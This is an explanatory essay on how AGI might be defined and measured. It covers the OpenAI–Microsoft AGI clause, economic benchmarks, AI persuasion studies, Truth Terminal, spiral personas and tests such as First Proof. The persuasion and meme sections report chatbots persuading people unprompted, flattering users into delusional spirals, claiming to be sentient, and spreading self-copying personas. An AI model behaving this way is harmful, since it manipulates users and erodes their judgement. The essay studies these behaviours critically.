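For several years, a great deal of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Under the partnership they began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

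In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

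Fletcher and Khan ask what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new value. If the money only had to come from OpenAI's products, a popular video game could in principle meet the profit condition. They also suggest that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the new terms, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to leave the decision to outsiders.

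The panel mattered for only six months. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft also kept a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone. Both companies had good reason to define AGI precisely, but they replaced the definition with fixed dates.

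### What money measures well and badly

Economic standards have advantages over exams. Customers who pay for work have a reason to check it, and they can stop paying if it is bad. These standards also offer a way to measure breadth. Dhar and colleagues' formula for generality requires a weight for each task, and an economic definition bases the weights on what people pay. The results are useful whether or not the AI is general, because a government preparing for unemployment needs to know how much work AI is doing.

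Some of these weights are strange. Looking after one's own child counts for nothing, while a nanny's work counts for the nanny's wage.

Revenue is hard to fake, but companies can count it in different ways. In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and would otherwise be $20 billion lower.

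A more serious problem is that a very capable AI may drive down the price of its own work. Suppose translators charge $50 a page for a million pages a year, and an AI then does the job for 50 cents a page. Even if people order ten times as many pages, spending on translation falls from $50 million to $5 million. Statisticians try to adjust output figures for falling prices, but company revenue and profit are not adjusted this way. Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from AI in the United States had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, more than three times OpenAI's revenue.

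Laws also affect an AI's economic impact. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI can't fully do a medical researcher's job unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients, and they think people shouldn't allow this. Banning such experiments reduces what an AI contributes to the economy without making it less capable.

### Forty years of electric motors

Even with favourable prices and laws, a new technology can take decades to show up in economic statistics. Thomas Edison's power station in New York began supplying electricity in 1882. In 1899, electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1919 they provided a little over half, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s.

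The delay had a lot to do with how factories worked. In an older factory, a steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. This saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand along the shaft, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. To take full advantage of this, they often needed a new building, and few wanted to scrap a factory that still made money.

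Slow adoption can hide a technology's value in growth figures. Suppose electric motors raise a factory's output by 40% once the owner has reorganised it. If 5% of factories have done this after 18 years, total output is 2% higher, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. If the share then rises to 55% over the next 20 years, the motors add about 0.9 points a year. The motors are equally good in both periods, but more factories reorganise each year in the second.

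Growth is therefore a lagging indicator of what a technology can do, since it changes only some time after the technology does. The observer from earlier thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is general. Suppose a general AI has a 10% chance of visibly raising national productivity in its first two years, and a narrow one has a 5% chance. If productivity does not visibly rise in that time, the observer's estimate should fall only to 19%.

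An economic boom would also be weak evidence of general AI. Electricity transformed the economy without being intelligent, and an AI that could only write software might do the same. As with breakthroughs, success across many unrelated jobs would be better evidence, if the AI itself did the work.

### Would anyone notice AGI?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and its use had immediate effects on the world. In their view, no threshold of AI capability would be as clear or have such immediate effects, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

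*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the economic effects of AI will take decades because several slow steps separate a capable model from a more productive economy. In Narayanan's slides of the same name, an LLM is an example of a new method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. People then have to adopt the product and change how they work. Companies have to train their staff and reorganise, and governments may have to change laws. Nadella, who is far more enthusiastic about AI, also told Patel that managing change is the real issue. He recalled that before email and spreadsheets, even a multinational company relied on faxes and office memos to make its forecasts.

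Narayanan and Kapoor also object to OpenAI's definition. They argue that whether AI outperforms humans at most valuable work depends on how people use AI as well as on the AI itself, so they consider it a category error to test for this in a laboratory. The economy would already have changed by the time anybody could confirm that the definition was met, so the definition could not serve as a warning.

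Slow adoption is a strong argument against defining AGI by its effects, but it leaves open whether a system has general intelligence. Those who make this argument set aside definitions based on how a system works internally, since they are interested in its effects on the world. Someone can agree that adoption is slow and still want to know whether a machine has a human breadth of ability.

Their forecast of decades is less certain than their point about definitions. It relies on the history of electricity, computers and the internet, but Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. An AI that can program can also do some of the work of integrating itself into a company. However, trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so the adoption figure is weak evidence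 of how soon the larger gains will come.

### Growth, revenue and software in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November, not far below the 5% that Nadella suggested for developed countries. However, this was only one quarter, and investment in AI contributed to the growth. Building a data centre counts towards output before its computers are in use.

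Output per hour is a better sign of whether AI is making workers more productive. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so these figures show no acceleration.

AI companies have large revenues but are not always profitable. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. If the $100 billion clause had survived and required actual profits, this loss would have counted as movement away from AGI, even though OpenAI's models were solving the Navier–Stokes problem at the time.

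In programming, a large gain in output can bring a much smaller gain for customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. In September, MIT Sloan reported that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

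A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), those 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release then takes 77 hours, and the team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56%. Alternatively, some of the extra code may have been less useful. In either case, counting only code would greatly overestimate what users gained.

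### Freelance projects and office tasks

Benchmarks of paid work can show what AI is able to do before companies have reorganised around it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score in July 2026 on the Remote Labor Index, which is built from real freelance projects, was 16.1%. This is slightly above the figure the Center for AI Safety gave for Fable 5.

This score is the share of projects completed, not the share of their total value. Scale AI, which helped to create the benchmark, reports that the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, or an average of $600 each, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total. If the 38 or so projects that the best AI completed were each worth $200, they would make up about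 5% of the total value. Weighting the projects as Mann proposes could therefore give a very different score.

GDPval covers work in 44 occupations across nine major industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write its 1,320 tasks, which call for products such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9% against professionals in December 2025. Two months earlier, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had been 2.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from the kind of work, since many of the index's freelance projects involve video, audio or 3D models, which are harder for an LLM to produce than a report.

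The more recent GDPval scores use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* compares models' work on the 220 public tasks in pairs, without revealing which model produced which, and turns the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, A should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with a rating of 1890, according to Artificial Analysis. Because the ratings compare models with one another, even a high rating does not show how often a professional would have done better. Employers also care about cost, and models differ in how much work they need to finish a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

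### Do economic benchmarks measure something distinct?

A benchmark of office tasks may still measure mostly the same thing as an academic exam. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?* using a public leaderboard from July 2026 that covered 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (models at particular effort settings). Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval. The main tests used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

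Zhu first used a structural test to look for hidden abilities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, as they would have if models that did well on one tended to do well on the other three beyond what their general strength predicted. The test found one general factor, which accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The next candidate accounted for only 0.9, well below the 1.57 it needed to stand out from random data. Newer models also tended to score higher on everything, but the test still found only one factor after Zhu removed this trend.

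In a predictive test, however, a single measure of general ability missed some useful information. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks, using either a single average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

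Both results can be true, because the predictive test can detect much smaller effects. A school might find that one general ability explains most of its pupils' grades, and that separate marks in mathematics and languages still predict physics grades slightly better than an overall average does. This would not prove that pupils have a distinct ability for physics.

The small gain also does not show a special economic ability. The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the economic scores less well. Someone who already knows a model's exam results therefore learns relatively little from its GDPval score.

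Zhu's tests compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so they cannot show whether a model that scores well on GDPval would also do well in a real job. Zhu notes that testing that would require a separate assessment on realistic professional tasks.

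## Persuasive messages and ideas that spread by themselves

An employer can check an AI's report before paying for it. Someone whom an AI has talked into a false belief is in a worse position, because the belief may affect what they check and whom they trust. People sometimes call a message that can do this a "mind-hacking meme", but the phrase can mean a message that changes one person's belief by argument, one that manipulates a person by getting past their judgement, or one containing an idea that people pass on to each other.

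These effects often occur separately. A doctor who explains why a patient should take a drug changes a belief without manipulating anyone. A swindler manipulates a victim and hopes the victim tells nobody. A joke can reach millions of people without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Measuring persuasion, manipulation and spread

Researchers usually measure persuasion in percentage points. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and then rate their agreement again, while a control group talks about something else. If the average final rating is 58 after the persuasive conversations and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points. An average effect of 8 points could mean everybody moved a little or a few people changed their minds completely.

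There is no standard scale for measuring manipulation. One sign of it is that a message persuades people equally well whether or not its claims are true. Another is that people give up their new belief once they learn how they came to hold it.

Researchers measure how ideas spread using the reproduction number, R, borrowed from epidemiology. *The power of a good idea* defines it as the number of new adopters that a typical adopter produces over the whole time they hold the idea. An idea spreads if R is above 1. Suppose 100 people start with an idea whose R is 1.2. They convince 120 others, who convince 144, and the tenth round brings in about 620 people. If R is 0.8, the tenth round brings in about 11, and the total number of adopters never passes 500. *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* applied the same method to social media by counting people who began posting about the disease after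 seeing other posts.

R depends on how often people repeat an idea as well as on how convincing it is. An argument that convinces half its listeners has an R of 0.5 if each convert repeats it to one person, while a slogan that only 2% of listeners pick up has an R of 2 if each person who picks it up repeats it to 100 people. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure only how convincing an AI is, so they provide little evidence about whether it could start a meme.

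### Conspiracy beliefs and debates

AI had an early success in changing beliefs that people rarely give up. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their evidence with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterevidence for each person's own arguments. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a rating dropping from 80 to 64, and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories they had not covered.

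GPT-4 Turbo did this almost entirely with true statements. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model persuaded people by argument, with little sign of manipulation. A patient human expert with the same facts might have done as well.

Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues compared GPT-4 with humans in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) by having 900 people debate one or the other. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, such as age and politics, and the topics varied in how strongly people felt about them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, though the result is compatible with anything from about 56% to 72%. Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage was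 small enough to be due to chance, according to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). With only about 75 people in each of its 12 conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

### What makes an LLM more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personal data matters little to AI persuasion, whereas the debates had suggested it was the key. In its experiments, which were much larger than the debates, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

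| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o in place of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Further training for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

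Larger models persuade more, but size matters less than how developers train a model after pretraining. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, though the two were about equally large, and it also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Extra training raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size on a laptop.

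The most persuasive models and instructions were generally those that produced the most factual claims, but they also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

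### AI against champion debaters

These experiments compared AI systems with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with increasingly skilled humans. In the main experiments, people rated a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

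| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of humans.

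The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write, not from deeper insight into its listeners. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Matching champion debaters under those limits is still impressive.

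A comparison can exaggerate AI's advantage if the human uses a less persuasive format. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots changed views on immigration about 50% more than a short video of a human advocate did, but a video cannot answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an LLM was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same LLM, so format alone could explain a gap of that size.

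Persuading people to give money is a harder test than changing their ratings. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. People may be more willing to give away a bonus from a study than their own savings, so the amounts are weak evidence about ordinary fundraising.

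Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. An AI that talked to the same people every week might have a larger lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

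These participants had all agreed to take part, and the median conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. Few people would discuss policy with a stranger for that long unless paid. A campaign that sent the same AI to voters' phones might therefore achieve much less.

### Getting past someone's judgement

The 2026 experiments also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied. This looks like manipulation, even if nobody intended it, if the test is whether a message works equally well when it is false. But the same was true when people listened to humans. Listeners rarely check facts mid-conversation, so anyone who sounds well informed can mislead them.

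An LLM can also influence people when nobody has told it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five LLMs in everyday conversations where users wanted information or advice, and found that the models used persuasive strategies nobody had requested. Humans who answered similar questions on Reddit relied more on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts than the LLMs did. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler).

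Agreement alone can mislead someone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfect reasoner into false beliefs. For example, suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being right and thinks a chatbot agrees with true ideas four times as often as with false ones, when in fact it agrees with everything. If the user treats three agreements as independent evidence, the odds that the idea is right rise from 1:9 to 64:9, or 88%. The user calculates correctly but is wrong to trust the chatbot. In the paper's model, warning users about flattery reduces the problem but does not remove it.

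This may be part of what happened to the chatbot users who believed in false breakthroughs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Because the study included only people who reported harm, these figures do not show how common such harm is. The logs alone cannot show how many of the delusions would have developed without a chatbot.

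People can learn some resistance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had done a role-playing exercise about how LLMs learn had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. If an AI persuaded half of an untrained group, it would persuade about 37% of a trained one. The result was only just statistically significant, so the study needs repeating.

### The AI that endorsed a cryptocurrency

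None of these experiments tested whether people pass an idea on. The best-known case of people passing on an AI's ideas is Truth Terminal, an account on X that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey started in June 2024. Ayrey built it by further training one of Meta's Llama models on his own conversations with Claude Opus. Its posts included jokes, manifestos and the teachings of a mock religion about an obscene internet image from the 1990s.

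*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes how the jokes brought in money. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous user created GOAT, a cryptocurrency named after the religion, and sent Truth Terminal a link. The account endorsed GOAT, and about a month later the coins were together worth more than $1 billion. Their value later settled at around $80 million.

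The AI wrote the posts, but people did most of the other work. Pranksters had made the image famous long before, a trader created the coin, and other traders promoted it. Speculators also gave Truth Terminal free coins, hoping it would advertise them.

Ayrey's role is less clear. Shortly after receiving Andreessen's grant, he told the Daily Dot that he did not post to the account and had deleted only two posts. After GOAT appeared in October, Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that he approved the posts. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing between branches of the model's output. In 2025 he told Walker that the AI could not post without his input. He says that before the endorsement of GOAT he asked the model several times, and it endorsed the coin in essentially every version.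 If so, he did not simply pick a lucky answer, but he still decided whether to publish it.

The coin's billion-dollar value is also a poor measure of how many people the AI persuaded. It is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so buyers need not have spent a billion dollars. Someone may also buy a coin only because they expect someone else to pay more for it soon. Blockworks points out that the same network had millions of joke coins, and that investors could justify choosing this one because AI agents had spent months creating it. The novelty of an AI author was part of the attraction, and a second AI with equally good jokes might not have that advantage.

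### The spiral personas of 2025

Adele Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts for the September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Lopez found many users who thought they had "awakened" a conscious personality in a chatbot, most often ChatGPT running GPT-4o. These personalities, which Lopez calls spiral personas, wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

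Users then helped the personas spread. They posted "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which recorded enough about one persona to recreate it elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. The chatbots wrote most of the material and often suggested the projects, while people opened the accounts, posted the texts and copied them from one model to another.

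Nobody has measured R for spiral personas, and it would be easy to overestimate, because a common cause can produce many cases at once even if few people pass the persona on. Lopez noticed that cases became much more common in early April 2025, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and fell off in August, when the company temporarily withdrew the model. Some users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own insights, which suggests that GPT-4o had produced similar ideas in separate conversations. If 900 of 1,000 cases began independently like this and 100 came from seeds, each case would have led to an average of 0.1 others, so R would be about 0.1.

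Readers of the essay disagreed about why people spread the texts. One argued that many users probably believed they were helping conscious beings in distress and so acted out of misguided kindness. This reader compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes how Christians copy the Bible but never mentions what they believe. Another reader found it useful to study the copying separately from the beliefs, since a claim can spread whether or not it is true. The first reader's objection still stands, because predicting which texts people will copy requires knowing why they copy them. Lopez replied that people could act for good reasons and still spread something harmful.

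A meme can succeed without an AI planning it, because the patterns that people copy most become common, just as a virus can spread without intent. *Persona Parasitology* argues that a pattern of information is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while belonging to a pattern that harms people.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, deliberately produced such patterns in simulated groups of AI agents by repeatedly varying messages and keeping the ones that spread best. In one run, agents working on software began planning a project to preserve whale sounds after one of them received a message about whales. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning made the agents almost immune. Many of the messages also came to use words about echoes, mirrors and resonance, much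 as the spiral personas did. These experiments show that selection can produce ideas that spread among AIs, but not whether those ideas would spread among people.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Studying one successful meme, however carefully, cannot show how much of its success was luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had the same songs compete for popularity several times. They invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

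All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became popular in each. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the website listed the songs by popularity, which made other people's choices more visible, the gap between hits and failures grew and the hits became even harder to predict.

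*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which researchers showed people false figures that reversed the songs' real popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real. An AI that could create thousands of fake fans might therefore turn a mediocre idea into a hit, but the success would be due more to the fake fans than to the idea.

Chance matters most at the beginning. Suppose an idea has an R of 1.2, and the number of people each adopter convinces varies randomly around that average (in a Poisson distribution). If one person starts it, the idea has about a 69% chance of dying out. If ten people start it independently, the chance that all ten chains die out is only about 2%. Truth Terminal had 113,000 followers soon after it endorsed GOAT, according to Blockworks, whereas most people who invent a joke tell it to a few friends. To compare an AI's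 memes with a human's, one would have to give them equally large audiences and count the memes that failed as well as those that spread.

### Does capturing minds take intelligence?

Some very simple things can hold people's attention or change their behavior. An advertising jingle can stay in a person's head for decades. A slot machine's unpredictable rewards keep people playing even when they know they will probably lose. A chain letter spreads because it promises luck to those who copy it and threatens those who don't. Clever people may have designed the jingle and the slot machine, but neither understands anything about the people it affects. A chain letter may not even have had a clever designer, because people copy the versions that persuade them and throw the others away.

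A viral meme is weak evidence of general intelligence. Suppose a general AI has a 50% chance of producing one in a year and a narrow text generator has a 40% chance. The chances are close because both systems can post constantly and need only one hit. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so an observer who gave the AI a 20% chance of being general should raise that only to about 24%.

Persuading people in conversation is better evidence of general ability than writing a catchy jingle, because it requires answering objections. The LLMs in the political experiments had to respond to individual people on hundreds of subjects, which takes broad knowledge and a good command of language. But persuasiveness does not track general ability closely. Extra training made an 8-billion-parameter model as persuasive as a far more capable one, and the AI's advantage over champion debaters disappeared when it had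 to write at their speed.

Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would surpass humans at persuasion "well before" it surpassed them in general intelligence, and warned that this might have strange results, according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that the events of 2025 proved him right.

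The spiral personas show that the strange results had arrived by then, but they are not evidence of superhuman skill at persuasion. The first strong evidence of that skill came from the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers, and it covers only text conversations. Whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on when an AI reaches the latter and on what would count as reaching it. If Altman's prediction is right, a persuasive AI is not proof of AGI, since he expected the persuasion to come first.

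### The experiment nobody should run

To fully test a mind-hacking meme, researchers would have to release it among people who did not know about the test. In spring 2025, University of Zurich researchers did something similar on a smaller scale. They secretly ran AI bots on a Reddit forum to see whether the bots could change users' political views, and the experiment caused international outrage, Walker reports. The scientific advantage of secrecy was that users were reading a forum they had chosen, not answering a paid survey. But they could not refuse to take part, and they had to judge the arguments without knowing that a machine had written them.

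The 2025 experiments on political persuasion avoided this problem. Ethics committees approved them, and all 76,977 participants gave informed consent. But consent can weaken the effect that researchers want to measure, because people who expect an AI to persuade them may be more careful. Researchers can accept a weaker effect when they study ordinary arguments, but it is a more serious problem when they study manipulation, because a warning may remove the effect entirely.

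Once an idea spreads beyond the original participants, researchers cannot get consent from the people it reaches. If 100 volunteers receive an idea with an R of 0.8, about 400 other people will eventually adopt it without having been asked. If R is above 1, there is no such limit, and the researchers cannot recall the idea or find everyone who needs an explanation. The success of a harmless idea, such as a joke or a tune, would show only that the AI can make something catchy. To show that an AI can get people to adopt beliefs against their better judgement, the researchers would have to let it do this to people who had not consented.

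## Designing a fair test from real achievements

Researchers should not release a mind-hacking meme to see whether it works, but they can run fair tests of discovery and business. Designing them is difficult because exams and real achievements have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Designed test | Real achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | A risk as soon as questions leak | Cannot produce a result that is truly new |
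| Repeatability | Many systems can take the same test | A published discovery leaves nothing to discover |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days for some proofs, years for a drug or a company |
| Cost | Expensive to write, cheaper to run again | Each new attempt costs money, including the failures |
| Breadth | Can cover many fields at once | Usually one field |

A discovery can be repeated if the solver never sees the earlier answers. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of the same Erdős conjecture contain three distinct arguments, which makes a single lucky find an unlikely explanation.

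### Skill that developers can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task does not show how intelligent a system is. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task they know about in advance. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

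(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when a task is less like anything the system has met before. Suppose two programs with very little built-in knowledge learn a new board game to the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after a million. They would probably draw a match, but by Chollet's measure the first program is about 10,000 times as intelligent as the second.

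Chollet's question is whether a system would cope with the next unfamiliar task, and AlphaFold would not. On this view, a proof is weak evidence of intelligence if the model that produced it has read most of published mathematics, and weaker still if the proof also took a huge amount of computing. The usual objection is that results matter however a system reached them, since a patient does not care how much data went into finding a cure. That is right about usefulness, but it does not show that the system could handle an unfamiliar task.

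Chollet's argument is strongest against a single achievement in a field where the system has had a lot of practice. If one model succeeded at many tasks unlike anything in its training, the numerator of his formula would be large too. Evolution also gives humans some knowledge they don't have to learn. Chollet allows for this in ARC-AGI, his set of visual puzzles, which is meant to require only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

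On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham suggested also testing whether an AI can play the latest popular video game. Adamczewski doubted that the result would help much in predicting how well the same AI would do as a temporary office worker. If he is right, the ability to generalise may consist of many separate abilities.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tests separate mental abilities instead of looking for a great achievement. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Each of these counts for 10% of the total:

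- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored about zero for storing long-term memories. This kind of weakness can go unnoticed when an AI produces a famous proof, but it shows quickly when an AI runs a small business. Mona, for example, bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of café staff.

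The total is less informative than the ten separate scores. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, but an employer would struggle to keep an employee who learned nothing from one week to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point themselves.

Testing each ability separately would miss much of what makes a real achievement difficult. A researcher has to choose a problem and use many abilities together for months, and a shopkeeper has to deal with people who lie. Separate tests also have a maximum score, so a model with full marks in mathematics could not gain another point by proving the Riemann hypothesis, and their questions can leak, as with any exam.

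### Ten unpublished lemmas

First Proof, the test of problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, had run three times by October 2026. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes the February round. The 11 organisers took ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger theorem) from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them.

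The best public models had proved two lemmas in the organisers' own trials, and outside groups proved one more by having several models check one another. OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google's six. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether these results came from better models, better software around the models, or help from mathematicians, though Google said no human had intervened. Some of the answers were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. From the second round onwards, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves and recruited expert referees.

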